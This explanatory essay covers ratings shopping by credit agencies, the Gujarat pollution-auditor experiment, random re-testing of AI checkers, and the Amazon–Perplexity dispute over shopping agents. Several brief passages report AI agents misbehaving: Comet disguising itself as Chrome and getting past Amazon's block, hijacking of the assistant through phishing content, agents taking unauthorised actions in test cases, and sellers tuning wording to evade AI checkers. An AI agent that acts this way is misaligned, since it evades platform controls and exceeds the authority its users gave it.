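A buyer who knows that the issuer asked three raters can subtract 0.85*σ* from the published score. The corrected score has a typical error of about 0.75*σ*, compared with 1*σ* for a single honest rating and 0.58*σ* for the average of all three scores. Hiding two of the scores therefore makes an informed buyer's estimate only a little less accurate.

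If some issuers ask one rater and others ask five, and buyers don't know how many each issuer asked, no single correction for rating inflation is right for all of them. If buyers assume that every issuer asks three, they mark down an issuer that asked only one for inflation its rating doesn't have, so that issuer has to start shopping for ratings too.

### Why it took until the 2000s

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings inflation appeared only thirty years later. Skreta and Veldkamp think complexity triggered it. When an asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so an issuer gains little from a second opinion.

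Suppose each extra notch raises a security's sale price by $200,000, each rating costs $50,000, and investors take the published rating at face value. If *σ* is 0.2 notches for a plain corporate bond, a second rating is worth about $23,000 to the issuer, so it doesn't buy one. If *σ* is 1.5 notches for a mortgage CDO, a second rating is worth about $169,000, a third $85,000 and a fourth $55,000. The issuer asks four agencies and publishes a rating that is about 1.5 notches too high, even though the agencies behave the same way in both cases. With only two agencies in the market, the overstatement would be 0.85 notches, which is why Skreta and Veldkamp expect more competition to make the bias worse.

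Having investors pay for ratings would remove the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could cause the market for information to collapse. One reason is that an investor who buys a rating reveals it by trading on it, so each investor would prefer that someone else paid.

### Trusting investors and cheap reputations

Skreta and Veldkamp's agencies are honest. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, allow them to lie as well. An agency that overrates a bad security earns its fee now but loses future business if the security fails and investors notice. Inflating pays when

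fee > chance of failure × value of the lost business.

With a fee of $500,000 and $5 million of future business at stake, an agency profits from inflating a rating as long as the chance that the security fails is below 10%. Few securities fail in a boom, so the threat of losing future business is weak. Bolton and colleagues predict that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions. They also find more inflation where more investors take ratings at face value.

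In their model, two agencies serve investors worse than one if both follow the same policy. Suppose an honest agency mistakenly gives 10% of bad securities a good rating. If issuers who fail at the first agency try a second, and the agencies' mistakes are independent, 19% get a good rating. The paper proposes that issuers pay before they learn the rating, which removes the agency's incentive to please them, and that agencies be required to publish every rating they produce, which stops issuers from choosing which ratings to show.

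Many investors before 2008 seem to have trusted the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded, in findings that the National Credit Union Administration (2015) later reprinted for a court case, that big financial firms and other investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies to tell them how risky a security was. But some investors may simply have needed a high rating. The Commission notes in its chapter on mortgage lending, *The Mortgage Machine*, that regulations encouraged or required many investors to hold highly rated securities. The unraveling argument does not account for a fund manager who is allowed to buy only triple-A securities. Such a manager has little reason to ask whether a triple-A is really an AA, and may prefer not to know if everyone else is buying it.

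### A certifier that tells buyers almost nothing

Sellers cannot shop for ratings when there is only one certifier, but that certifier can still profit by withholding information from buyers. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier's most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

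The five-quality market from the start of this reference shows why. Buyers pay the quality they expect, and a certifier can examine products for a fee. Suppose it publishes exact quality. The most it can earn from five sellers, one of each quality, is 4.5, by charging 1.5 to the sellers of qualities 3, 4 and 5. (The other two stay silent and sell for 1.5 each.)

Suppose the certifier publishes only "passed" and sets the bar so low that every product passes. If buyers assume the worst of an unlabelled product, they pay 1 for it and 3, the overall average, for a labelled one. The label is therefore worth 2 to every seller, so the certifier charges 2, every seller pays, and it collects 10. Buyers learn nothing about any product they buy, even though they assume the worst of unlabelled ones.

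A rival certifier could end this by offering to publish exact quality, since the seller of quality 5 would much prefer to be known as a 5. Lizzeri finds that competition can bring full disclosure. This result differs from those of the previous two papers because Lizzeri's buyers know each certifier's policy and draw the right conclusion from a missing label. Naive investors who see one good rating don't ask about the ratings they can't see.

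Coarse labels are also common outside finance. *Coarse Grades* mentions Underwriters Laboratory, which passes or fails products and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. The American Energy Star label likewise shows only that an appliance met a standard. An agent that can also read the mandatory EnergyGuide label doesn't need the star, because EnergyGuide gives the appliance's actual energy use.

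### What the agencies actually did

The theories disagree about whether the agencies were honest. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, provide some evidence from 916 CDOs rated by one of the top agencies. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's own model would have allowed to be triple-A with the share the agency approved. The approved share was frequently larger. The less triple-A the model allowed, the more the agency added, and Griffin and Tang couldn't explain the additions by the likely legitimate reasons. The deals with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the triple-A CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA. After allowing for the additions and the looser default standard, the average triple-A tranche had about as much protection as a BBB one should have.

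This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that honest raters make random errors and issuers pick the highest rating, because random errors would not be largest where the issuer most needed them.

Evidence for pure shopping is more mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. That fits shopping, because an issuer with a single rating may have hidden a worse one. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that triple-A CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. They also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which they call catering. The two studies measured different outcomes at different times, so both could be right, but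 I put more weight on catering because of the pattern in the adjustments.

A buyer who subtracts 0.85*σ* corrects for shopping among honest raters. If the raters are also loosening their standards to match the most lenient one, the correction is too small, and even a security with three triple-A ratings may be no safer than one with fewer.

Whether competition caused this is disputed. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates as it became a third big agency alongside Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch grew faster, Moody's and S&P gave companies higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. However, Fitch might have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reran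 the analysis with controls for such industry differences and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The effect of a third competitor on corporate bond ratings is therefore uncertain, but the CDO evidence doesn't depend on it.

### The case for the agencies

Witt (2010), a former Moody's manager, told the Commission that the rating agencies had become scapegoats. He said Moody's failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble before 2007, but so did almost every other major participant in the market. His argument has considerable merit. In the CDO example above, a wrong belief about national house prices is enough to turn a one-in-50-million risk into a 5% one, without any corruption. If every agency held the same wrong belief, publishing all three ratings wouldn't have helped, just as asking ten AI agents that share a model doesn't help.

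The agencies' ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better than their ratings of mortgage securities, although issuers paid for both. So payment by the rated party can't be the whole explanation, and it has to combine with something that mortgage deals had and corporate bonds mostly lacked, such as complexity, a short history of defaults, or a few banks bringing a great many deals.

The losses were also smaller than the downgrades suggest. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who found that mortgage securities issued without a government-backed guarantee had lost less than $350 billion by the end of 2013, about 6.5% of their pre-crisis value. Triple-A subprime securities did well compared with other parts of the market. A downgrade is a revised forecast, and many of the securities that Moody's downgraded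 later paid most of what they owed.

I find this persuasive for the original mortgage securities but not for the CDOs, which the 6.5% figure excludes. A shared mistake about house prices also can't explain the pattern that Griffin and Tang found. It would have made the model's results too favorable for every deal, but it would not have led analysts to make the largest upward adjustments to the deals that scored worst in the model.

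### The same question about insurers' private loans

After the crisis, American insurance regulators stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities and had them modelled independently. According to Debevoise's *Private Credit Investments by Insurance Companies* (2026), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the state regulators coordinate, has since expanded its own modelling of complex securities. For many other investments, ratings still determine how much capital insurers must hold.

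The argument has therefore moved to private credit, which is lending by funds and insurers outside banks and public bond markets. Many of these loans have a private letter rating, which only the paying investor sees. Having the investor pay removes the conflict of interest only if the investor wants an accurate rating. An insurer gains from a generous rating even when it knows the true risk, because it needs less capital for a highly rated bond.

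*Rating Without Market Discipline*, a Columbia Business School study, put insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds at $46 billion in 2018 and $481 billion, or 12.2% of their bond portfolios, in 2025. It found that these bonds had more write-downs but fewer downgrades than publicly rated bonds in the same regulatory class. These figures come from a critique of the study, *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing* (2026), so the interpretation is contested.

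In September 2026, two economists at the Chicago Fed reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) separated the extra yield investors demand for default risk from the extra yield they demand for bonds that are hard to sell. They found that bonds with private ratings carried additional risk. When regulators proposed a change to capital charges, the life insurers it would affect most increased their use of private ratings.

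Regulators have responded slowly. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its valuation office the power to challenge ratings it considers an unreasonable measure of risk. The power was due to take effect in January 2026 but had been delayed as of June, according to KBRA (2026), a rating agency with an interest in the outcome. JD Supra's *Private Credit Fund Investments* puts the threshold for a challenge at a gap of three notches or more between the rating and the regulators' own assessment. That would catch grossly inflated ratings but miss ordinary ratings shopping, since the best of three ratings with a typical error of one notch is on average only 0.85 notches too high. An insurer could hold bonds that all have slightly inflated ratings without triggering a review.

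The law bars the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from regulating how agencies arrive at their ratings. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains that the SEC has told insurers and other users that they are responsible for judging the quality of a rating.

In late 2025, Colm Kelleher, the chair of UBS, accused insurers of ratings shopping and called it a "looming systemic risk", and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said alarm bells were starting to go off (Alternative Credit Investor, *Insurers and private credit*, 2025). By September 2026, the NAIC was defending its supervision to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Insurance Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). By then it was also adding checks on ratings and valuations for insurers' private credit, which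 Rodriguez puts at $1.2 trillion (*NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, 2026).

In October, Moody's warned about rated note feeders, which repackage a stake in a private credit fund as rated debt so that an insurer needs less capital to hold it. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* that Moody's considers the feeders' credit risk untested. Their structure may remind readers of CDOs.

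### A seller with fifty AI checkers

Shopping for a favourable verdict will be much cheaper when the checker is a language model. A bank had to pay an agency and wait. A seller who wants a report that its mattress is durable, or that its used car is fairly priced, can ask fifty models for a few cents each and attach the kindest answer to the listing. With independent errors that answer would be 2.25*σ* too high, and with a correlation of 0.6 about 1.4*σ*. (Correlated errors hurt a buyer who wants a second opinion, but they do at least leave a seller less to shop among.)

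A buyer's agent could correct for this if it knew that the seller had asked fifty, but it usually won't know. A rating agency knows when a bank has come to it, so a regulator can order it to publish every rating it gave. But a seller can run a downloadable model on its own computer as often as it likes without anyone else knowing. A rule like Bolton and colleagues' would have to apply to reports from a named checking service that keeps a public log of every request. Even then, the seller could test different wordings privately and make one official request with the wording that scored best.

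An agent shouldn't put much weight on a report the seller supplies unless the seller had no say in who wrote it. If the agent picks a checker itself and runs it on the product's records, the seller can't choose among verdicts. The agent's shopper also has less reason than the insurers to want an inflated rating, because most people buying a mattress gain nothing from one. But a purchasing manager who needs a certificate on file before a contract can go through may be as happy with a flattering one as an insurer is, and an agent following that manager's instructions will accept the first certificate that passes.

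## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

It is hard to know how the rating agencies would have behaved if the banks hadn't paid them. The evidence is better for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, because the regulator let researchers change the rules for half of a group of factories and keep the old rules for the rest.

The old rules came from a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to send the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a yearly report by an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

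The scheme had safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

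The Board didn't trust the reports and hardly used them, so manufacturers asked the court to scrap the scheme. The court refused in 2010 and, according to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case, ordered the Board to put the data to "meaningful use".

### The experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They worked with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

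- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew about the 20% but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

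Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 of the 473 plants.

### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Repeat measurements found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. These results ruled out two innocent explanations for the auditors' figures, that plants cleaned up exactly as much as the law required or that the government chose a limit most plants could just meet.

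The auditors also reported too few very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a plant's actual pollution. A plant that had invested in better filters therefore looked the same in the audit reports as one that hadn't.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
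| Dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditor's reading and repeat reading, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many dust readings just under the limit.

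Some of the gap under the old rules may not be the auditors' fault. They visited by appointment while the colleges arrived unannounced, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. But that can't explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Plants under the new rules also knew when the auditor was coming.

The new rules changed how the same firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules.

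### What the plants did

Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that the economists belong to, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few very heavily polluting plants under the old rules. It drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

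The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The Board's penalties explain why. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was over ten times the limit. A truthful report therefore gave only the dirtiest plants much reason to clean up.

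Accurate auditors also couldn't do anything about plants that filed no report. About 30% of plants didn't file in a given year under either set of rules, although the law allowed the Board to close them for it. Duflo and colleagues found that pollution fell less among the plants that did file, and they take this as a sign that some of the worst polluters didn't file under the old rules.

The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They call the calculation tentative, partly because it counts the cost of pollution-control equipment but not the cost of running it.

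### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment measured their combined effect but not the effect of each one. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups with about 30 plants in each, too few to measure much.

They also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor with a higher fixed fee and no repeat measurements could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, since lenient auditors would get more customers. With random assignment alone, the old price wouldn't cover the laboratory tests.

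Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, and there was no such jump at the other plants. This is good evidence that the bonus had an effect, but it is weaker than a randomised comparison, because anything else that changed for those plants at that moment could have caused the same jump. The bonus can't explain the whole increase in reported pollution, since these auditors were already reporting more in the first season.

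Repeat measurements seem to have mattered too. When the colleges began surprise visits to plants under the old rules, auditors with a recently re-measured client became more accurate at other plants under those rules. Higher income probably wasn't enough by itself, because firms that earned the higher fee at some plants kept misreporting at others. There is no separate evidence on the effect of random assignment.

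### What Gujarat kept

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than auditors whom the polluter picks and pays. This is a fair point about the direction of the result, but the size of the misreporting was less obvious, as was whether plants would respond by polluting less. The blogger also credited the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the Board.

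3ie, which helped fund the study, describes what happened next in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The Board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but they needed the court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019 nobody was repeating the measurements, and the Board's officials read through the reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the Board had taken up the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later.

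Gujarat therefore adopted the changes with the least separate evidence behind them and left out one that has some. An official reading a report can spot a missing page or an odd number, but not a plausible number that the auditor made up. India's national audit office, the CAG, later reviewed the scheme. According to Lokmat Times, it criticized the audit reports for lacking data on chimney emissions and for not being open to the public. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2010 comparison, so it is unclear how truthful the auditors are now.

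Gujarat has also tried measuring pollution without auditors. Factories in Surat installed devices that send live readings of their dust emissions to the regulator, and these readings made it possible to trade pollution permits. According to J-PAL, plants in the trading scheme emitted 20 to 30% less than plants outside it.

In August 2025 India introduced environmental auditors nationally. The rules published by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment, but they also list company-commissioned audits among an auditor's tasks and leave fees to later guidelines. They give a new agency the duty of monitoring auditors but don't mention repeat measurements as part of it. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest over who pays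 the auditors. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be few people to act on an honest report.

### Random re-tests for AI checkers

An AI checker reading a listing is in some ways like an official reading an audit report. Suppose some sellers on a marketplace overstate the capacity of their power banks. The checker can compare a listing with reviews and the seller's laboratory certificate, but it can't measure the battery.

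The marketplace could copy the Gujarat experiment. It would assign each product a checker at random from several companies, so that sellers couldn't shop for a lenient one, and pay the checker a flat fee. Every quarter it would also pick some products at random, buy a few units through an ordinary customer account and send them to a laboratory. A seller would pay a penalty if the laboratory found its claim false, and a checking company would earn more if its verdicts matched the laboratory's.

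The following numbers are invented. A power bank sells 1,000 units a quarter at $30 each. Overstating its capacity adds $3 of profit per unit, so the lie earns *D* = $3,000 a quarter. A re-test costs $250, including the units, and exposes a false claim 95% of the time. Lying pays only while the chance *q* of exposure is below *D*/(*D* + *L*), as in the first section, so the penalty *L* has to be larger than

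*D* × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

| Products re-tested each quarter | Chance of exposing a lie | Penalty must exceed | Cost of re-tests per unit sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | $312,800 | 0.25 cents |
| 2% | 1.9% | $154,900 | 0.5 cents |
| 5% | 4.75% | $60,200 | 1.25 cents |
| 10% | 9.5% | $28,600 | 2.5 cents |
| 20% | 19% | $12,800 | 5 cents |

Re-testing 5% of products keeps the claim truthful, as long as the seller would actually lose $60,200, about half a year's sales. This costs just over a cent per power bank, while re-testing every product every quarter would cost 25 cents.

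Many sellers couldn't pay that much, or would disappear first, so their penalty is whatever the marketplace already holds, such as a staked warrant. With a $13,000 deposit, the marketplace would have to re-test 20% of products, the same rate as in Gujarat, but this would still cost only 5 cents per unit. For a product that sells 20 units a quarter, the seller gains only $60 by lying, so a re-test rate of about 0.5% is enough with the same deposit, and it costs around 6 cents per unit.

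Large penalties make laboratory mistakes expensive for honest sellers. If the laboratory wrongly fails 1% of honest products, then at a re-test rate of 5% and a penalty of $60,200, an honest seller loses an average of $30 a quarter, or 3 cents per unit, which is more than the testing costs. The marketplace can prevent most of this loss by having a second laboratory test fresh units before punishing anyone. If the two laboratories' mistakes are unrelated, the honest seller's average loss falls to about 30 cents a quarter. The second test also lets a few more liars escape, so the penalty has to rise to about $63,500.

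The AI checker makes the scheme cheaper by choosing which products to re-test in addition to the random ones. Suppose it flags half of the false claims and 2% of the honest ones, and the marketplace re-tests everything it flags. If 5% of claims are false, that adds about 4.4% of products to the testing. An ordinary liar then faces a 50% chance of exposure, so a penalty of about $3,000 would deter it. But a seller who has found wording that the checker never flags faces only the random re-tests, and deterring that seller still takes a penalty above $60,200. The marketplace should therefore set its penalty and its random re-test rate as if the checker had missed the lie.

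Re-tests also measure how accurate the checking companies are. Re-testing 5% of 10,000 products each quarter gives the marketplace 500 results, or 100 for each of five companies. If a company is wrong about 10% of products, its measured error rate will usually fall between 4% and 16%. That is precise enough to expose a company that approves almost everything in a market full of false claims, but not to rank two good ones. The bonus formula should also avoid a flaw in the one used in Gujarat, which averaged readings that were too high with readings that were too low, so an auditor could have scored well by making mistakes in both directions.

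The scheme suits a power bank better than a repair, because repair work can destroy the evidence. It also depends on the marketplace continuing to pay for re-tests that expose its own sellers, whose sales earn it commission. The Board in Gujarat put off the re-tests even though it had no commission to lose.

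## Who the shopping agent works for, and what it may see

A marketplace can also keep outside agents from checking its sellers. Amazon has tried to do this to Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that finds and buys products for the user. The case is relevant because the economic argument assumes that the agent can see what sellers disclose and that it works for the buyer.

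### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, 2025. According to Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and agreed to stop when Amazon objected. In August 2025, Amazon found that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping inside customers' own accounts while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

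Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, in her view, a customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the order never took effect because the federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended it during the appeal.

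The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on August 4, and its reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Only the browser, on the user's own computer, contacts Amazon. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the word means a person. They treated the assistant as a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. In a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon had compared this defence to an arsonist blaming the postman for a mail bomb.

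The judges also worried that a broader reading could criminalize merely using an AI browser. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. Courts might treat an agent differently if its own servers contacted the shop, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service.

The appeals court denied Amazon a rehearing on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and on September 21 it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with activity on Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon means the statement that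 those servers never contact Amazon's directly, and can prove it was false, Amazon could revive the hacking claim. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on the new complaint.

LinkedIn has used contract law successfully against a data company. It lost an anti-hacking argument against hiQ in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon may have a harder case, because its message to Muse users refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed", and it would presumably rather not sue its customers. It would have to show that Perplexity is also bound by those conditions, or is responsible when customers break them.

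### Should an agent have to identify itself?

Amazon's central demand is that agents identify themselves. In March 2026 it tightened its terms to require this of every AI agent, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*.

One is security. Kaba cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant and that it would follow an obvious phishing email to a malicious website. Amazon can't manage such risks if it can't tell which visitors are agents. Perplexity says that customers' passwords stay on their own devices, and Meta says Muse can use a password without seeing it. Neither measure prevents an agent from misbehaving while logged in. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a UK government report in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases.

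The other reason is Amazon's relationship with its customers. Amazon says it has spent billions of dollars on a store that suits each shopper, and that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option. For example, Comet doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's refusal to take part.

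Security is a good reason to identify an agent, but a weaker reason to block it. Customers' experience is a still weaker reason to block it, because customers who dislike what the agent buys can stop using the agent.

Identification can hurt buyers, however, because a shop that recognises an agent can show it different prices or leave out the cheapest seller. An agent that looks like any other visitor sees what other visitors see. Hygiene inspectors and the engineering colleges in Gujarat arrived unannounced for the same reason. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and also forbid shops to treat them worse than people. Checking compliance would still require some anonymous visits, which a regulator could make.

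In *Consumer Agents*, a 2026 law review article, Van Loo argues that Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is part of a pattern. The technology for shopping assistants and similar tools has long existed, Van Loo writes, but businesses have used lawsuits and technical barriers to stop them. For example, the app Block Party let Twitter users press one button to block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. It closed after Twitter ended its free access. Van Loo traces the problem to the 1930s, when Congress gave unions access to workers and imposed special duties on investment advisers but did nothing comparable for people who help consumers.

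Amazon has blocked others too. In November 2025 it told OpenAI's crawlers to stay away, including the one ChatGPT uses to look up live information, after similar steps against Meta, Google and Perplexity (Modern Retail, 2025). Crawlers can ignore the file that contains this instruction, as eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" agent has bought products from other companies' websites since April 2025. Those companies should be able to refuse under the rule Amazon applies to restaurants.

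Blocking agents weakens the pressure on sellers to be honest. In the earlier example, agents that caught 80% of lies had to handle more than half of sales to deter lying. Suppose 70% of shoppers use such agents, but 40% of their purchases are in a store that blocks the agents. The agents then check only 42% of sales, and lying becomes profitable again. Sellers who trade only in that store face no outside agents, though the store's own assistant may check them.

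### How an assistant earns money from sellers

An agent with full access may still favour whoever pays its owner. Rating agencies paid by issuers illustrate this risk, but some sources of income distort an agent's advice more than others.

| Where the money comes from | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Showing products whose sellers pay |
| Commission from some shops | Sending buyers to those shops, even if others are cheaper |
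| The same percentage fee from every shop | Expensive products, and buying something over buying nothing |
| The platform's own products | Its own goods, and purchases inside its app |
| A subscription paid by the shopper | Keeping the shopper satisfied, whichever product wins |

Suppose a kettle costs $100 at a shop that pays a 4% commission and $97 at a shop that pays none. Recommending the more expensive shop earns the assistant's owner $4 and costs the shopper an extra $3. Few shoppers would notice, since they use the assistant to avoid comparing prices themselves.

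Some companies have promised to limit how payments affect what they show users. When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on completed purchases and that the fee would not influence product results. But it also listed offering the checkout as a factor in ranking merchants that sell the same product. The fee was therefore not supposed to affect which kettle ChatGPT recommended, but joining the scheme could affect which merchant sold it. When OpenAI announced advertisements in January 2026, it said they would be labelled and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Google has long said that it does not accept payment to rank a site higher in its ordinary search results, though it sells labelled advertisements beside them.

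Amazon's letter to Perplexity lists what helps customers find products in its store: reviews, price, availability, delivery speed, return rates and the customer's own history. It doesn't mention advertising, which brought Amazon $68.6 billion in 2025, according to FashionUnited. In May 2026 Amazon combined its shopping agents into "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on a customer's full purchase history. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether Amazon's profit margins and advertisers affect the recommendations.

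Outsiders can hardly check these promises, because they see the recommendation but not the payments or instructions behind it. GPT-5.1's honesty as an expert depended almost entirely on the objective its owner wrote, so an instruction to favour certain sellers would probably work. The agents in the mock shop avoided products tagged as sponsored, which protects shoppers from visible advertising but not from an assistant whose owner has told it which products to prefer.

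A regulator could measure steering by ordering a company to ignore sellers' payments for a random half of requests. If paying sellers won 35% of recommendations when payments counted and 30% when they were ignored, about 1,400 similar requests in each half would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. A large assistant probably handles that many requests in minutes.

### Rules already in force

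The United States has no federal law written for shopping agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of payments that might affect the weight people give a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should apply to agents in theory, but it is unclear whether anyone will enforce them. The FTC's AI cases in 2024 were about exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", and not about agents with conflicts of interest.

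European Union law is more specific. Since 2022 it has required traders to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher ranking in search results, and the Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from favoring their own products over rivals' in rankings. Both rules were written for lists of results, so it is less clear how they apply to an assistant that names one product or buys it without showing alternatives. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because it classifies systems by high-risk uses such as hiring, and recommending household goods for a hidden commission isn't one of them.

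The United Kingdom relies on general consumer law, under which a hidden payment behind a recommendation could count as a misleading omission. Since April 2025 its competition regulator has been able to decide such cases itself and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

### Loyalty, disclosure and a right of access

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the companies that build and run agents to be fiduciaries, who must act in the user's best interests within the task they were given, as a lawyer or trustee must. They would apply this duty especially in finance, health care and other areas where a bad choice does serious harm. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a June 2026 proposal that is still a discussion draft, would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider "to the detriment of the user" and set up a registry of trusted providers at the FTC.

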